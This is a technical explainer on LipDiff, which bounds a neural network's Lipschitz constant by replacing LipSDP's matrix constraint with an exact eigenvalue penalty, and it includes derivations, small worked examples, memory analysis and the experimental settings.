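# LipDiff: bounding the Lipschitz constant of a neural network with a first-order form of LipSDP

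## What LipSDP computes and why it runs out of memory

LipDiff is an algorithm that computes upper bounds on how fast a neural network's output can change as its input changes. An older optimisation problem, LipSDP, gives tight bounds, but standard software runs out of memory when solving it for all but small networks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced LipDiff in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* to find the same bounds with less memory.

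A feedforward neural network repeatedly multiplies a vector by a weight matrix, adds a fixed vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation, to each entry of the result. Each entry is a neuron, and the neurons between the input and output form the hidden layers. The ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

### The Lipschitz constant and the norm product

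The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which $\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$ holds for every pair of inputs, where both norms are Euclidean. A Lipschitz bound is any number that is provably at least $L$, and smaller bounds are called tighter.

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph 3 points higher for "cat" than for "dog", and the difference between the two scores has a Lipschitz bound of 6. No change to the photograph of length less than 3/6 = 0.5, even one chosen by an adversary, can bring that difference to zero, so "dog" cannot overtake "cat". A bound of 12 would also be valid but would guarantee only 0.25. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the bound covers the whole vector of scores, the guaranteed distance must also be divided by √2, because the difference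 between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the vector that contains them.

Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that it remains NP-hard when these networks have no biases and every output weight is 1, although such networks are convex and therefore easy to minimise. For networks with two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any given factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time upper bound for deeper networks,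 including LipSDP's, must therefore overestimate the constant by arbitrarily large factors on some of them.

Of the Lipschitz bounds in common use, the norm product takes the least compute. It is the product of the largest singular values of all the weight matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the usual activations do not increase the distance between two inputs. The norm product is therefore a valid bound, because the Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their separate constants.

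The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is often a loose upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. It is exact only if each activation layer maps the direction that one matrix stretches most onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most, and in practice these directions tend to misalign. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case with wide layers, random directions, and matrices that stretch strongly in only one direction. In that case, each activation layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so its product is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or nearly 100. Real weight matrices are less extreme, and Scaman and Virmaux treat this factor as the largest improvement one could hope for over the product bound.

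### From slope constraints to a matrix inequality

LipSDP uses the fact that ReLU, tanh and sigmoid are slope-restricted, meaning that the line between any two points on the graph has a slope between 0 and 1. The norm product doesn't use this property. Fazlyab and colleagues used it to formulate a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the variables must have no negative eigenvalues, or no positive ones, depending on the sign convention.

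The derivation is short for a network with one hidden layer and a single number as output,

$$f(x) = v\,\sigma(Wx + b_0) + b_1,$$

where $v$ is a row vector with one entry per neuron. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, and let $\Delta z$ be the resulting change in the hidden layer after the activation. The biases cancel. The input to neuron $i$ changes by $W_i\Delta x$, where $W_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W$, and the slope restriction puts $\Delta z_i$ somewhere between 0 and that number. In one inequality,

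$$\Delta z_i\,(W_i\Delta x - \Delta z_i) \ge 0 .$$

Now give each neuron a non-negative weight $\tau_i$, its multiplier, and add up the inequalities. The sum $2\sum_i \tau_i\,\Delta z_i(W_i\Delta x-\Delta z_i)$ is never negative for changes that the network can produce. The output changes by $v\Delta z$, and the aim is to show that $(v\Delta z)^2 \le \zeta\|\Delta x\|^2$ for some number $\zeta$. It is enough to show that

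$$(v\Delta z)^2 - \zeta\|\Delta x\|^2 + 2\sum_i \tau_i\,\Delta z_i(W_i\Delta x-\Delta z_i) \le 0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, since dropping a non-negative term from the left side leaves the wanted inequality. The left side is a quadratic form in the stacked vector $(\Delta x, \Delta z)$, and it is never positive exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalue:

$$M=\begin{bmatrix} -\zeta I & W^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(\tau)\\ \mathrm{diag}(\tau)W & -2\,\mathrm{diag}(\tau)+v^{\top}v\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0 .$$

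LipSDP minimises $\zeta$ over all $\zeta$ and $\tau \ge 0$ that satisfy this condition, and the Lipschitz bound is $\sqrt{\zeta}$. Every feasible point, meaning any $\zeta$ and $\tau$ that satisfy the constraints, gives a valid bound, and the minimisation finds the smallest one.

The multipliers form a diagonal matrix, with one number per neuron, because a denser matrix can make the bound invalid. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, a variant with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons, and presented it as their most accurate. It is invalid because it applies the slope rule to the difference between two neurons' changes, and ReLU can break that rule. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −2 to 0. The first neuron's output rises by 1 and the second's stays at 0. The changes in output then differ by 1 while the changes in input differ by −1,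 and 1 does not lie between 0 and −1. Pauli and co-authors published a counterexample, after which Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) added a footnote in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* conceding that in general only diagonal multipliers certify a bound. From here on, "LipSDP" means the diagonal version, which the original paper calls LipSDP-Neuron.

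### Two neurons by hand

The ReLU network with one input, two hidden neurons, no biases, $W=(1,-1)^\top$ and $v=(1,1)$ computes $\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)=|x|$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Both weight matrices have largest singular value √2, so the product of their norms is 2.

For LipSDP, try $\tau=(1,1)$ and $\zeta=1$:

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\\-1&1&-1\end{bmatrix}=-uu^\top,\qquad u=(1,-1,1)^\top .$$

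The quadratic form is $-(\Delta x-\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2)^2$, which is never positive, so the point is feasible. The bound is √1 = 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

The norm product cannot give a bound below 2 on these weights because it holds for every activation that does not stretch distances, as Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. The absolute value is one such activation, and with it in place of ReLU, the same weights compute $|x|+|-x|=2|x|$, which has constant 2. The slope restriction excludes the absolute value because its slope is −1 for negative inputs. Syed and Hu also note that the norm product corresponds to a feasible point of LipSDP, so LipSDP's optimum is never worse than the norm product. Here that point is $\tau=(2,2)$, $\zeta=4$.

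If we change one sign and take $v=(1,-1)$, the ReLU network computes $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)=x$. Its Lipschitz constant is again 1, but LipSDP gives 2. The point $\tau=(2,2)$, $\zeta=4$ is still feasible, and no feasible point has a smaller $\zeta$. For $\Delta x=1$ and $\Delta z=(1,-1)$, the slope terms vanish for any multipliers and the quadratic form equals $4-\zeta$, so $\zeta$ must be at least 4. A linear activation $\sigma(z)=z$ would produce these same changes. LipSDP's bound must hold for this activation too, because its slope is always 1, which the restriction allows. With it, the same weights compute $f(x)=2x$, which has Lipschitz constant 2.

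The gap between 2 and 1 comes from LipSDP itself, so more computation can't close it. A solver that stopped early on the same problem might report 2.3. The extra 0.3 would be solver error, which more iterations could remove. LipDiff can affect only this solver error.

### How loose LipSDP is, and whether anything beats it

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, identify the quantity that LipSDP bounds and call it the formal global Lipschitz constant. This is the largest stretch the network could have if each neuron's slope could take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. In the second example, the two ReLU neurons are never active together, but the formal constant is calculated as if they could be. Because the slopes vary independently, the constant also does not depend on the biases, even though biases help determine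 which neurons can be active together.

For one hidden layer and a single output, LipSDP's bound is at most √(π/2), about 1.25, times the formal constant. Wang, Prakriya and Jha prove this by showing that LipSDP is the dual of a known SDP relaxation with that guarantee. They also cite a result that improving the factor for the underlying matrix problem is NP-hard. The guarantee does not extend to the true constant, which can be lower than the formal one.

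LipSDP can give a tighter bound for sigmoid networks with no extra computation. It accepts any slope interval, and sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives this value as a correction to earlier papers that used 1. Using 1/4 instead of 1 divides the bound by 4 for each hidden layer. ReLU and tanh reach slope 1, so their bounds don't improve.

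A tighter bound for ReLU networks has to use more than the slope of ReLU. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) characterised every quadratic inequality that changes in a layer of ReLU neurons must satisfy. On a toy network with three ReLU neurons, LipSDP's standard constraints gave a bound of 1.2528, and a relaxed version of the complete set gave 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random input pairs was also 1.1817, so the new bound was exact to four decimals. However, it requires $4^n$ matrix conditions for $n$ neurons, which is 64 for the toy network and about $10^{60}$ for a hundred neurons. A subset of the new constraints that needs less computation left the bound at 1.2528. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023)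 had earlier used ReLU-specific multipliers for the Lipschitz constant near a given input, but the resulting SDPs were intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs.

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) extends LipSDP to activations such as MaxMin, which sorts pairs of neurons, but does not tighten the bound for ReLU. Syed and Hu still describe LipSDP as the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee for slope-restricted activations. The ReLU results do not contradict this, since the improvement came only from the exponentially large set.

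### Where the memory goes

The matrix $M$ has one row for each input and one for each hidden neuron. A network that reads 784-pixel digits through 500 neurons gives a side of 1,284. More layers add more blocks. With two hidden layers, and $\Lambda_k$ for the diagonal matrix of layer $k$'s multipliers, the constraint becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}-\zeta I & W_0^\top\Lambda_1 & 0\\ \Lambda_1W_0 & -2\Lambda_1 & W_1^\top\Lambda_2\\ 0&\Lambda_2W_1&-2\Lambda_2+v^\top v\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0 .$$

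Convolutional networks produce especially large matrices because each filter contributes a neuron for every position in the image. Wang and colleagues list an SDP matrix with 22,529 rows and columns for a modest six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Storing every entry at eight bytes each would take about 4 gigabytes, though most entries are zero, so the matrix itself can take far less.

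The memory problem comes from the interior-point methods that general-purpose solvers use. These methods take Newton steps and keep $M$ strictly inside the feasible region by adding a penalty, $-\log\det(-M)$, that grows without limit at the boundary. The derivatives of this penalty involve the inverse of $M$, which is usually dense even though $M$ is mostly zeros. The solver therefore stores several dense matrices the size of $M$: the dual matrix, factorisations and search directions. Each Newton step also needs a second derivative for every pair of variables, which requires another dense matrix with a row for each multiplier.

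The solver needs much more memory if the modelling software instead passes it the constraint as one equation per matrix entry. An $N \times N$ matrix then produces $N(N+1)/2$ equations, and the Newton system needs a table with that many rows and columns. For $N=1{,}284$, there are 824,970 equations and the table takes about 5.4 terabytes, compared with 13 megabytes for $M$ written out in full. The formulation also affects speed in practice. Xue and colleagues found that solving the dual form of LipSDP was almost always much faster than solving the primal.

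Running time also grows steeply with network size. On a nine-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 82 seconds for a one-hidden-layer network with 1,500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. They reached 50,000 neurons, in 500 layers of 100, only by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the norm product's looseness at each split.

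Chordal-LipSDP, a method by Xue and colleagues, divides the problem without that loss. In the matrix above, each layer shares non-zero blocks only with its neighbours. Graph theory calls this pattern chordal, and it guarantees that the large matrix satisfies its eigenvalue condition exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices that each satisfy the condition and each cover two consecutive layers. Chordal-LipSDP replaces the one large constraint with these small ones, plus an equation requiring the small matrices to sum to the large one, and has the same optimal value as LipSDP.

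They tested it on 50 random networks with two inputs, two outputs, widths from 10 to 50 and depths from 5 to 50. It was clearly faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers, but not always at 10 layers or fewer, probably because of the overhead of the extra constraints. It also used more resources. They sometimes added multipliers for nearby pairs of neurons, which turned out not to certify a bound. With these multipliers, the 125-gigabyte machine sometimes killed the process on the largest network, which had about 2,450 hidden neurons.

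Splitting the matrix by layers helps with deep networks but does little for wide ones. A network with one hidden layer has only one block, which is the whole matrix. In an image network, the block that joins the pixels to the first convolutional layer is already very large. Wang and colleagues report that chordal methods still could not handle practical networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Their reformulation keeps the matrix whole and penalises its largest eigenvalue, which a solver can estimate by multiplying the matrix by vectors.

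## Replacing the matrix constraint with an eigenvalue penalty

Wang and colleagues replace LipSDP's matrix constraint with a penalty for violating it. The difficulty is choosing a large enough penalty. If it is too small, the minimum falls below LipSDP's optimum and may no longer bound the Lipschitz constant. After rewriting LipSDP as a maximisation problem, they calculate a sufficient penalty from the weight matrices alone.

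### The bound as a maximisation problem

We again consider the one-hidden-layer network $f(x)=v\,\sigma(Wx+b_0)+b_1$ and ask how much its output can change, given the slope constraints, when the input moves by at most one unit.

$$\max_{\Delta x,\Delta z}\; v\Delta z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta z_i(\Delta z_i-W_i\Delta x)\le 0\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \|\Delta x\|\le 1 .$$

If a pair $(\Delta x,\Delta z)$ satisfies the slope constraints, so does every multiple of it, including negative ones. We can therefore consider only input changes of length at most 1 and omit the absolute value from the objective. The maximum is the formal Lipschitz constant of Wang, Prakriya and Jha, since each $\Delta z_i$ can lie anywhere between 0 and $W_i\Delta x$.

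This problem is not convex. Shor's relaxation, a standard way of turning quadratic problems into SDPs, stacks 1, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ into a vector $u$ and works with the matrix $X=uu^\top$. The objective and constraints are linear in the entries of $X$, which has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation keeps the eigenvalue condition but drops the rank condition, so its maximum is at least as large as the original problem's.

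Every SDP has a dual, which finds the smallest ceiling on the maximum that a weighted sum of the constraints can prove. With weights $\tau_i$ for the slope constraints and $\gamma$ for the length constraint, the dual here is

$$\min_{\zeta,\tau,\gamma\ge 0}\ \zeta\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{bmatrix}\gamma-\zeta&0&v\\0&-\gamma I&W^\top\mathrm{diag}(\tau)\\v^\top&\mathrm{diag}(\tau)W&-2\,\mathrm{diag}(\tau)\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0 .$$

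Multiplying this matrix by $(1,\Delta x,\Delta z)$ from both sides gives

$$2v\Delta z-\zeta+\gamma(1-\|\Delta x\|^2)+2\sum_i\tau_i\,\Delta z_i(W_i\Delta x-\Delta z_i)\le 0 .$$

The last two terms are non-negative whenever the constraints hold, so $2v\Delta z\le\zeta$ and the Lipschitz bound is $\zeta/2$. The factor of 2 appears because a symmetric matrix contains $v$ twice.

The original LipSDP has variables $\hat\zeta$ and $\hat\tau$ and minimizes $\hat\zeta$, the square of the bound. A feasible point $(\hat\zeta,\hat\tau)$ with $\hat\zeta>0$ gives a feasible point of the new problem with $\gamma=\sqrt{\hat\zeta}$, $\zeta=2\sqrt{\hat\zeta}$ and $\tau=\hat\tau/\sqrt{\hat\zeta}$. Conversely, eliminating the first row and column of the new matrix (a Schur complement) and rescaling gives a feasible point of the original problem with $\hat\zeta=\gamma(\zeta-\gamma)$ and $\hat\tau=(\zeta-\gamma)\tau$.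 Its bound $\sqrt{\gamma(\zeta-\gamma)}$ is the geometric mean of $\gamma$ and $\zeta-\gamma$, so it is at most their arithmetic mean $\zeta/2$. The optimal values therefore satisfy $\zeta=2\sqrt{\hat\zeta}$, and both problems give the same Lipschitz bound.

### How large the penalty must be

The obvious way to replace the matrix constraint is to minimise $\zeta+\rho\max(0,\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the constraint matrix and $\rho$ is a fixed weight. The only remaining constraint is that the variables be non-negative, which an algorithm can enforce by setting negative values to zero. If $\rho$ is large enough, the penalty is exact, meaning that the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. However, this formula doesn't show how large $\rho$ must be.

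The answer depends on the trace of $X$, the sum of its diagonal entries. For any symmetric matrix $Z$,

$$\max(0,\lambda_{\max}(Z))=\max\{\langle X,Z\rangle : X\succeq 0,\ \mathrm{tr}(X)\le 1\},$$

where $\langle X,Z\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Putting a weight $\rho$ on the eigenvalue in one problem is thus the same as capping the trace of $X$ at $\rho$ in its dual. Liao, Ding and Zheng (2023), in *An Overview and Comparison of Spectral Bundle Methods*, prove that these two problems have equal optimal values when the capped one has a strictly feasible point. The cap does no harm if some optimal $X$ satisfies it. If $\rho$ exceeds the trace of every optimal $X$, the penalised problem also has the same solutions as the original, not just the same value.

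Nobody knows the optimal $X$ before solving the problem, and LipSDP's relaxation has no explicit limit on the trace. Wang and colleagues add one. For $X=uu^\top$ the trace is $1+\|\Delta x\|^2+\|\Delta z\|^2$, and the first two terms come to at most 2. The slope constraint puts $\Delta z_i$ between 0 and $W_i\Delta x$, so

$$\Delta z_i^2\le (W_i\Delta x)^2\le \|W_i\|^2=:a_i .$$

Adding the constraints $\Delta z_i^2\le a_i$ to the maximisation problem does not change its solution, because every allowed pair already satisfies them. In the relaxation, however, they cap the trace at $2+\sum_i a_i$, which takes one pass over the weights to compute.

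### EP-LipSDP and the shift argument

Each new constraint needs its own non-negative dual variable $\lambda_i$. The constraint matrix becomes

$$C=\begin{bmatrix}\sum_j a_j\lambda_j+\gamma-\zeta&0&v\\0&-\gamma I&W^\top\mathrm{diag}(\tau)\\v^\top&\mathrm{diag}(\tau)W&-2\,\mathrm{diag}(\tau)-\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\end{bmatrix},$$

and the exact-penalty problem, EP-LipSDP, is

$$\min_{\zeta,\lambda,\tau,\gamma\ge 0}\ \zeta+\Big(2+\sum_j a_j\Big)\max(0,\lambda_{\max}(C)) .$$

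The paper's Theorem 1 establishes that the minimum is $2\sqrt{\hat\zeta}$ for LipSDP's optimal $\hat\zeta$, so that half of it is LipSDP's bound. The minimum cannot be higher than the constrained optimum, because the penalty is zero at every feasible point. To show that it cannot be lower, take any non-negative values of the variables and suppose that $\lambda_{\max}(C)=\alpha>0$. Leave $\tau$ alone and make three changes:

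$$\gamma\to\gamma+\alpha,\qquad \lambda_i\to\lambda_i+\alpha\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \zeta\to\zeta+\Big(2+\sum_j a_j\Big)\alpha .$$

The top-left entry of $C$ changes by $\sum_j a_j\alpha+\alpha-(2+\sum_j a_j)\alpha=-\alpha$. The other diagonal entries also fall by $\alpha$, and the off-diagonal entries stay the same. The new matrix is $C-\alpha I$, whose largest eigenvalue is 0, so the new point is feasible. Its objective value is the new $\zeta$, which equals the old $\zeta$ plus the old penalty.

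Every infeasible point therefore corresponds to a feasible point with the same objective value. The variables $\lambda_i$ make this possible, because without them only $\tau$ could lower the last diagonal block, and changing $\tau$ would also change the off-diagonal blocks.

The argument applies at every point, whether or not it is optimal. For any non-negative $\zeta,\lambda,\tau,\gamma$, half the value of the loss is a valid Lipschitz bound, provided that the loss uses the exact largest eigenvalue. (The printed proof in the paper's appendix writes the cost as $\zeta/2$ in places without also halving the penalty. The costs match when both terms are as in the definition above.)

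At the weight $2+\sum_j a_j$, a minimiser may be infeasible, but some feasible point then has the same cost. With any larger weight, applying the shift to an infeasible point would strictly reduce the cost, so every minimiser is feasible. The bound is the same in both cases.

EP-LipSDP is still convex, because $C$ depends linearly on the variables and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is a convex function of its entries. Every local minimum of the loss is therefore a global minimum, although the loss has kinks, for instance where the largest eigenvalue crosses zero.

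### Why the added constraints do not tighten the bound

Redundant constraints often improve an SDP relaxation. They exclude nothing from the original problem, but they can exclude some of the extra matrices that the relaxation allows. Wang and colleagues prove that theirs have no such effect on LipSDP. Take any feasible point with $\lambda\neq 0$, replace $\tau_i$ by $\tau_i+\lambda_i$ and $\gamma$ by $\gamma+\sum_j a_j\lambda_j$, and set $\lambda$ to zero. The value of $\zeta$ stays the same, and the quadratic form of $C$ changes by

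$$-\sum_i\lambda_i\Big[(\Delta z_i-W_i\Delta x)^2+a_i\|\Delta x\|^2-(W_i\Delta x)^2\Big]\le 0 ,$$

since $(W_i\Delta x)^2\le a_i\|\Delta x\|^2$. The point remains feasible, so anything provable with the extra variables is provable without them.

The earlier two-neuron network that computes $x$ gives a numerical example of this. The change that kept LipSDP's bound at 2, $\Delta x=1$ with $\Delta z=(1,-1)$, also satisfies the new constraints, which require $\Delta z_i^2\le 1$, so the minimum of EP-LipSDP is 4 and the bound is still 2. Raising the penalty weight would not help. Wang and colleagues leave the search for more useful redundant constraints to future work.

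### The absolute value in EP-LipSDP form

For the network that computes $|x|$, with $W=(1,-1)^\top$ and $v=(1,1)$, both rows of $W$ have length 1. The penalty weight is $2+1+1=4$. LipSDP's optimal point $\hat\zeta=1$, $\hat\tau=(1,1)$ becomes $\zeta=2$, $\gamma=1$, $\tau=(1,1)$, $\lambda=(0,0)$, and

$$C=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1&1\\0&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-2&0\\1&-1&0&-2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0 and −3, each occurring twice. There is no penalty, the loss is 2, and the bound is 1, as before.

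We can try a lower $\zeta$ of 1.5, with $\gamma=0.75$ and the same $\tau$ and $\lambda$. The first two diagonal entries of $C$ become −0.75, and the largest eigenvalue rises to 0.1712. The loss is $1.5+4\times0.1712=2.185$, so the bound is 1.092, which is valid but looser than 1. The shift turns this point into a feasible one with $\zeta=2.185$, $\gamma=0.921$ and $\lambda=(0.171,0.171)$. Absorbing $\lambda$ into the other variables and converting back to the original LipSDP gives $\hat\zeta=1.164$ and a slightly smaller bound of 1.079.

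With a weight of 2 instead of 4, the loss at the same infeasible point would be 1.842. Half of that is 0.921, which is less than the true constant and so is not a valid bound. The smallest exact weight for this network is 3, because an optimal change is $\Delta x=1$, $\Delta z=(1,0)$, with trace $1+1+1=3$. The cap of 4 is larger because it allows both neurons to change by 1. Calculating the smallest exact weight in general would require knowing the solution, so a formula that can be used in advance has some slack.

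### Several layers and several outputs

In a deeper network, the change that reaches a neuron has already passed through other layers. Let $W^{(0)},\dots,W^{(d-1)}$ be the weight matrices that lead into the $d$ hidden layers, and let $\|W^{(i)}\|$ be the largest singular value of $W^{(i)}$. The squared change of neuron $j$ in layer $k$ is at most

$$c_{kj}=\|W^{(k-1)}_j\|^2\prod_{i=0}^{k-2}\|W^{(i)}\|^2 ,$$

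which is the squared length of the neuron's own row of weights times the squared norms of all earlier matrices. The penalty weight becomes $2+\sum_{k,j}c_{kj}$. With two hidden layers, the constraint matrix is

$$C=\begin{bmatrix}s&0&0&v\\0&-\gamma I&W^{(0)\top}\Lambda_1&0\\0&\Lambda_1W^{(0)}&-2\Lambda_1-S_1&W^{(1)\top}\Lambda_2\\v^\top&0&\Lambda_2W^{(1)}&-2\Lambda_2-S_2\end{bmatrix},$$

where $s=\sum_{k,j}c_{kj}\lambda^{(k)}_j+\gamma-\zeta$, and $\Lambda_k$ and $S_k$ are diagonal matrices containing $\tau^{(k)}$ and $\lambda^{(k)}$. Raising $\gamma$ and every $\lambda^{(k)}_j$ by $\alpha$, and $\zeta$ by the penalty weight times $\alpha$, again produces $C-\alpha I$. Theorem 2 in the paper is the resulting statement for any number of layers: the minimum of the loss is twice LipSDP's bound.

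The weight can grow quickly with depth. Suppose three hidden layers have 100 neurons each, every row of weights has length 1, and every matrix has largest singular value 3. The layers contribute 100, 900 and 8,100 to a total weight of 9,102. An eigenvalue of only 0.001 adds about 9.1 to the loss and 4.6 to the Lipschitz bound. Liao and colleagues warn that too large a weight can make a penalised problem hard to solve.

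A smaller weight would also keep the penalty exact. One redundant constraint per layer could replace the one per neuron. It would limit $\|\Delta z^{(k)}\|^2$ to the product of the squared norms of the first $k$ matrices. The same shift then works with a single $\lambda$ for each layer. In this example the weight would be $2+9+81+729=821$.

For a network with several outputs, a matrix $V$ replaces the row $v$, and the quantity to maximise is $\|V\Delta z\|^2$. This objective is already quadratic, so $V$ does not appear in the first row and column. For one hidden layer,

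$$C=\begin{bmatrix}\sum_j a_j\lambda_j+\gamma-\zeta&0&0\\0&-\gamma I&W^\top\mathrm{diag}(\tau)\\0&\mathrm{diag}(\tau)W&-2\,\mathrm{diag}(\tau)-\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)+V^\top V\end{bmatrix}.$$

The penalty weight and the shift are the same as before. The loss now bounds the squared change in the output, so the Lipschitz bound is the square root of the loss instead of half the loss. At a feasible point, this bound is $\sqrt\zeta$. For $|x|$, the minimum loss is now 1 instead of 2, and the bound is again 1. With more layers, $V^\top V$ goes into the last diagonal block.

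### What came from spectral bundle methods

Replacing an SDP with an eigenvalue problem is a much older technique than LipDiff. Helmberg and Rendl used it in *A Spectral Bundle Method for Semidefinite Programming* (1997) because interior-point methods could not exploit the sparse structure of large problems from combinatorial optimisation. Their equivalence holds for SDPs where every feasible $X$ has the same trace. A standard example is the relaxation of Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. In this relaxation, every diagonal entry of $X$ is 1, so the trace is the number of nodes, which is also the weight on the eigenvalue.

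*The spectral bundle method with second-order information* (Helmberg, Overton and Rendl, 2014) states the underlying condition, which is that some weighted sum of the constraint matrices must equal the identity. Moving the dual variables along that combination shifts the whole matrix by a multiple of $I$ and changes the dual objective by an amount set by the trace. Wang and colleagues point out that LipSDP lacks this property. Their redundant constraints give it a one-sided version. Raising $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $\zeta$ together always shifts $C$ downwards, but the opposite move can make $\gamma$ or $\lambda$ negative. This is why EP-LipSDP penalises only positive eigenvalues, whereas the constant-trace form uses the eigenvalue whatever its sign.

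Ding and Grimmer (2020), in *Revisiting Spectral Bundle Methods*, had already used the penalty for SDPs without a constant trace, with a weight above the trace of any optimal solution, and analysed how fast the bundle method converges. That method approximates the eigenvalue function from below, using a few eigenvectors from current and past steps, and solves a small SDP to choose each new point. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the penalised objective, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps in general and $1/\varepsilon$ under a condition that most SDPs satisfy. LipDiff uses the penalised objective but minimises it with simpler subgradient steps. Wang and colleagues also credit Dathathri and co-authors, who in 2020 applied the eigenvalue approach to a different SDP, used to check a network's robustness near a given input.

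The LipDiff paper adds two things to the theory: the layer-by-layer trace bound, which gives LipSDP a penalty weight that can be computed in advance, and the direct shift proof. It also claims an advance in allowing the weight to equal the trace bound, where earlier results required it to be strictly larger. This is a smaller step than it sounds, because Liao and colleagues (including Yang Zheng, who also worked on LipDiff) had already shown that the optimal values agree when the two are equal, given a strictly feasible point. The shift proof does not need that condition, and it shows that the loss is a valid bound even far from the optimum.

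## How LipDiff runs and when its answer is a guarantee

LipDiff minimises the EP-LipSDP loss with the tools used to train neural networks. PyTorch computes the derivatives, and an optimiser adjusts $\zeta$, $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\lambda$ while the network's weights stay fixed.

### One run

The program computes the penalty weight from the network's weight matrices and gives the variables their starting values. Each iteration then goes as follows:

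1. Build $C$, or a routine that multiplies $C$ by a vector.
2. Estimate the largest eigenvalue and compute the loss.
3. Differentiate the loss and take a step with Adam, an optimiser that scales each variable's step by the recent size of its derivatives.
4. Set any negative variable to zero.

After a fixed number of iterations, the program returns the loss, half of which is the Lipschitz bound for a network with one output. Wang and colleagues omit the fourth step from their pseudocode but include it when they discuss the method. The bound depends on this step, because a negative multiplier would reverse the slope inequality it multiplies.

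Multiplying by $C$ does not require storing $C$. For one hidden layer and a vector $u=(u_0,u_x,u_z)$,

$$Cu=\big(s\,u_0+v\,u_z,\;\; -\gamma u_x+W^\top(\tau\circ u_z),\;\; u_0v^\top+\tau\circ(Wu_x)-(2\tau+\lambda)\circ u_z\big),$$

where $s$ is the top-left entry of $C$ and $\circ$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The main cost is one multiplication by $W$ and one by $W^\top$, about as much as running the network forwards and backwards once.

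The derivatives also have a simple form. If the largest eigenvalue is positive and occurs only once, with unit eigenvector $q=(q_0,q_x,q_z)$, then

$$\frac{\partial\lambda_{\max}}{\partial\tau_i}=2\,q_{z,i}\,(W_iq_x-q_{z,i}).$$

This is twice the slope expression from LipSDP, with $q_x$ as the change in the input and $q_z$ as the change in the hidden layer. It is negative when neuron $i$ could not have produced the change $q_{z,i}$, and a downhill step then raises that neuron's multiplier. When $C$ has no positive eigenvalue, the penalty is zero and only the derivative with respect to $\zeta$ is non-zero, so the step lowers $\zeta$.

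In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) minimised a similar loss to check whether small changes to a given image could change its classification. They needed optimisers such as Adam to keep the minimisation stable. On one network, some derivatives were around 1,000 while the corresponding variables ended near 0.01.

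Wang and colleagues used these settings on three classifiers, two of them for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

| Network | Rows in $C$ | Iterations | Initial step size | Groups | Lanczos steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,041 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 2 | 15 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 4 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 2,000 | 0.06 | 5 | 50 |

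Over each group of iterations, the step size decays exponentially to a tenth of its initial value, then resets for the next group. The number of Lanczos steps determines how accurately each iteration estimates the eigenvalue.

The results depend somewhat on these choices. The code repository from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) includes a sample run on the fully connected network with three groups and 20 Lanczos steps. It gives a bound of 4.98 in 10 seconds, while the settings in the table gave 4.90 in 29 seconds. LipSDP's optimum for this network is 4.82.

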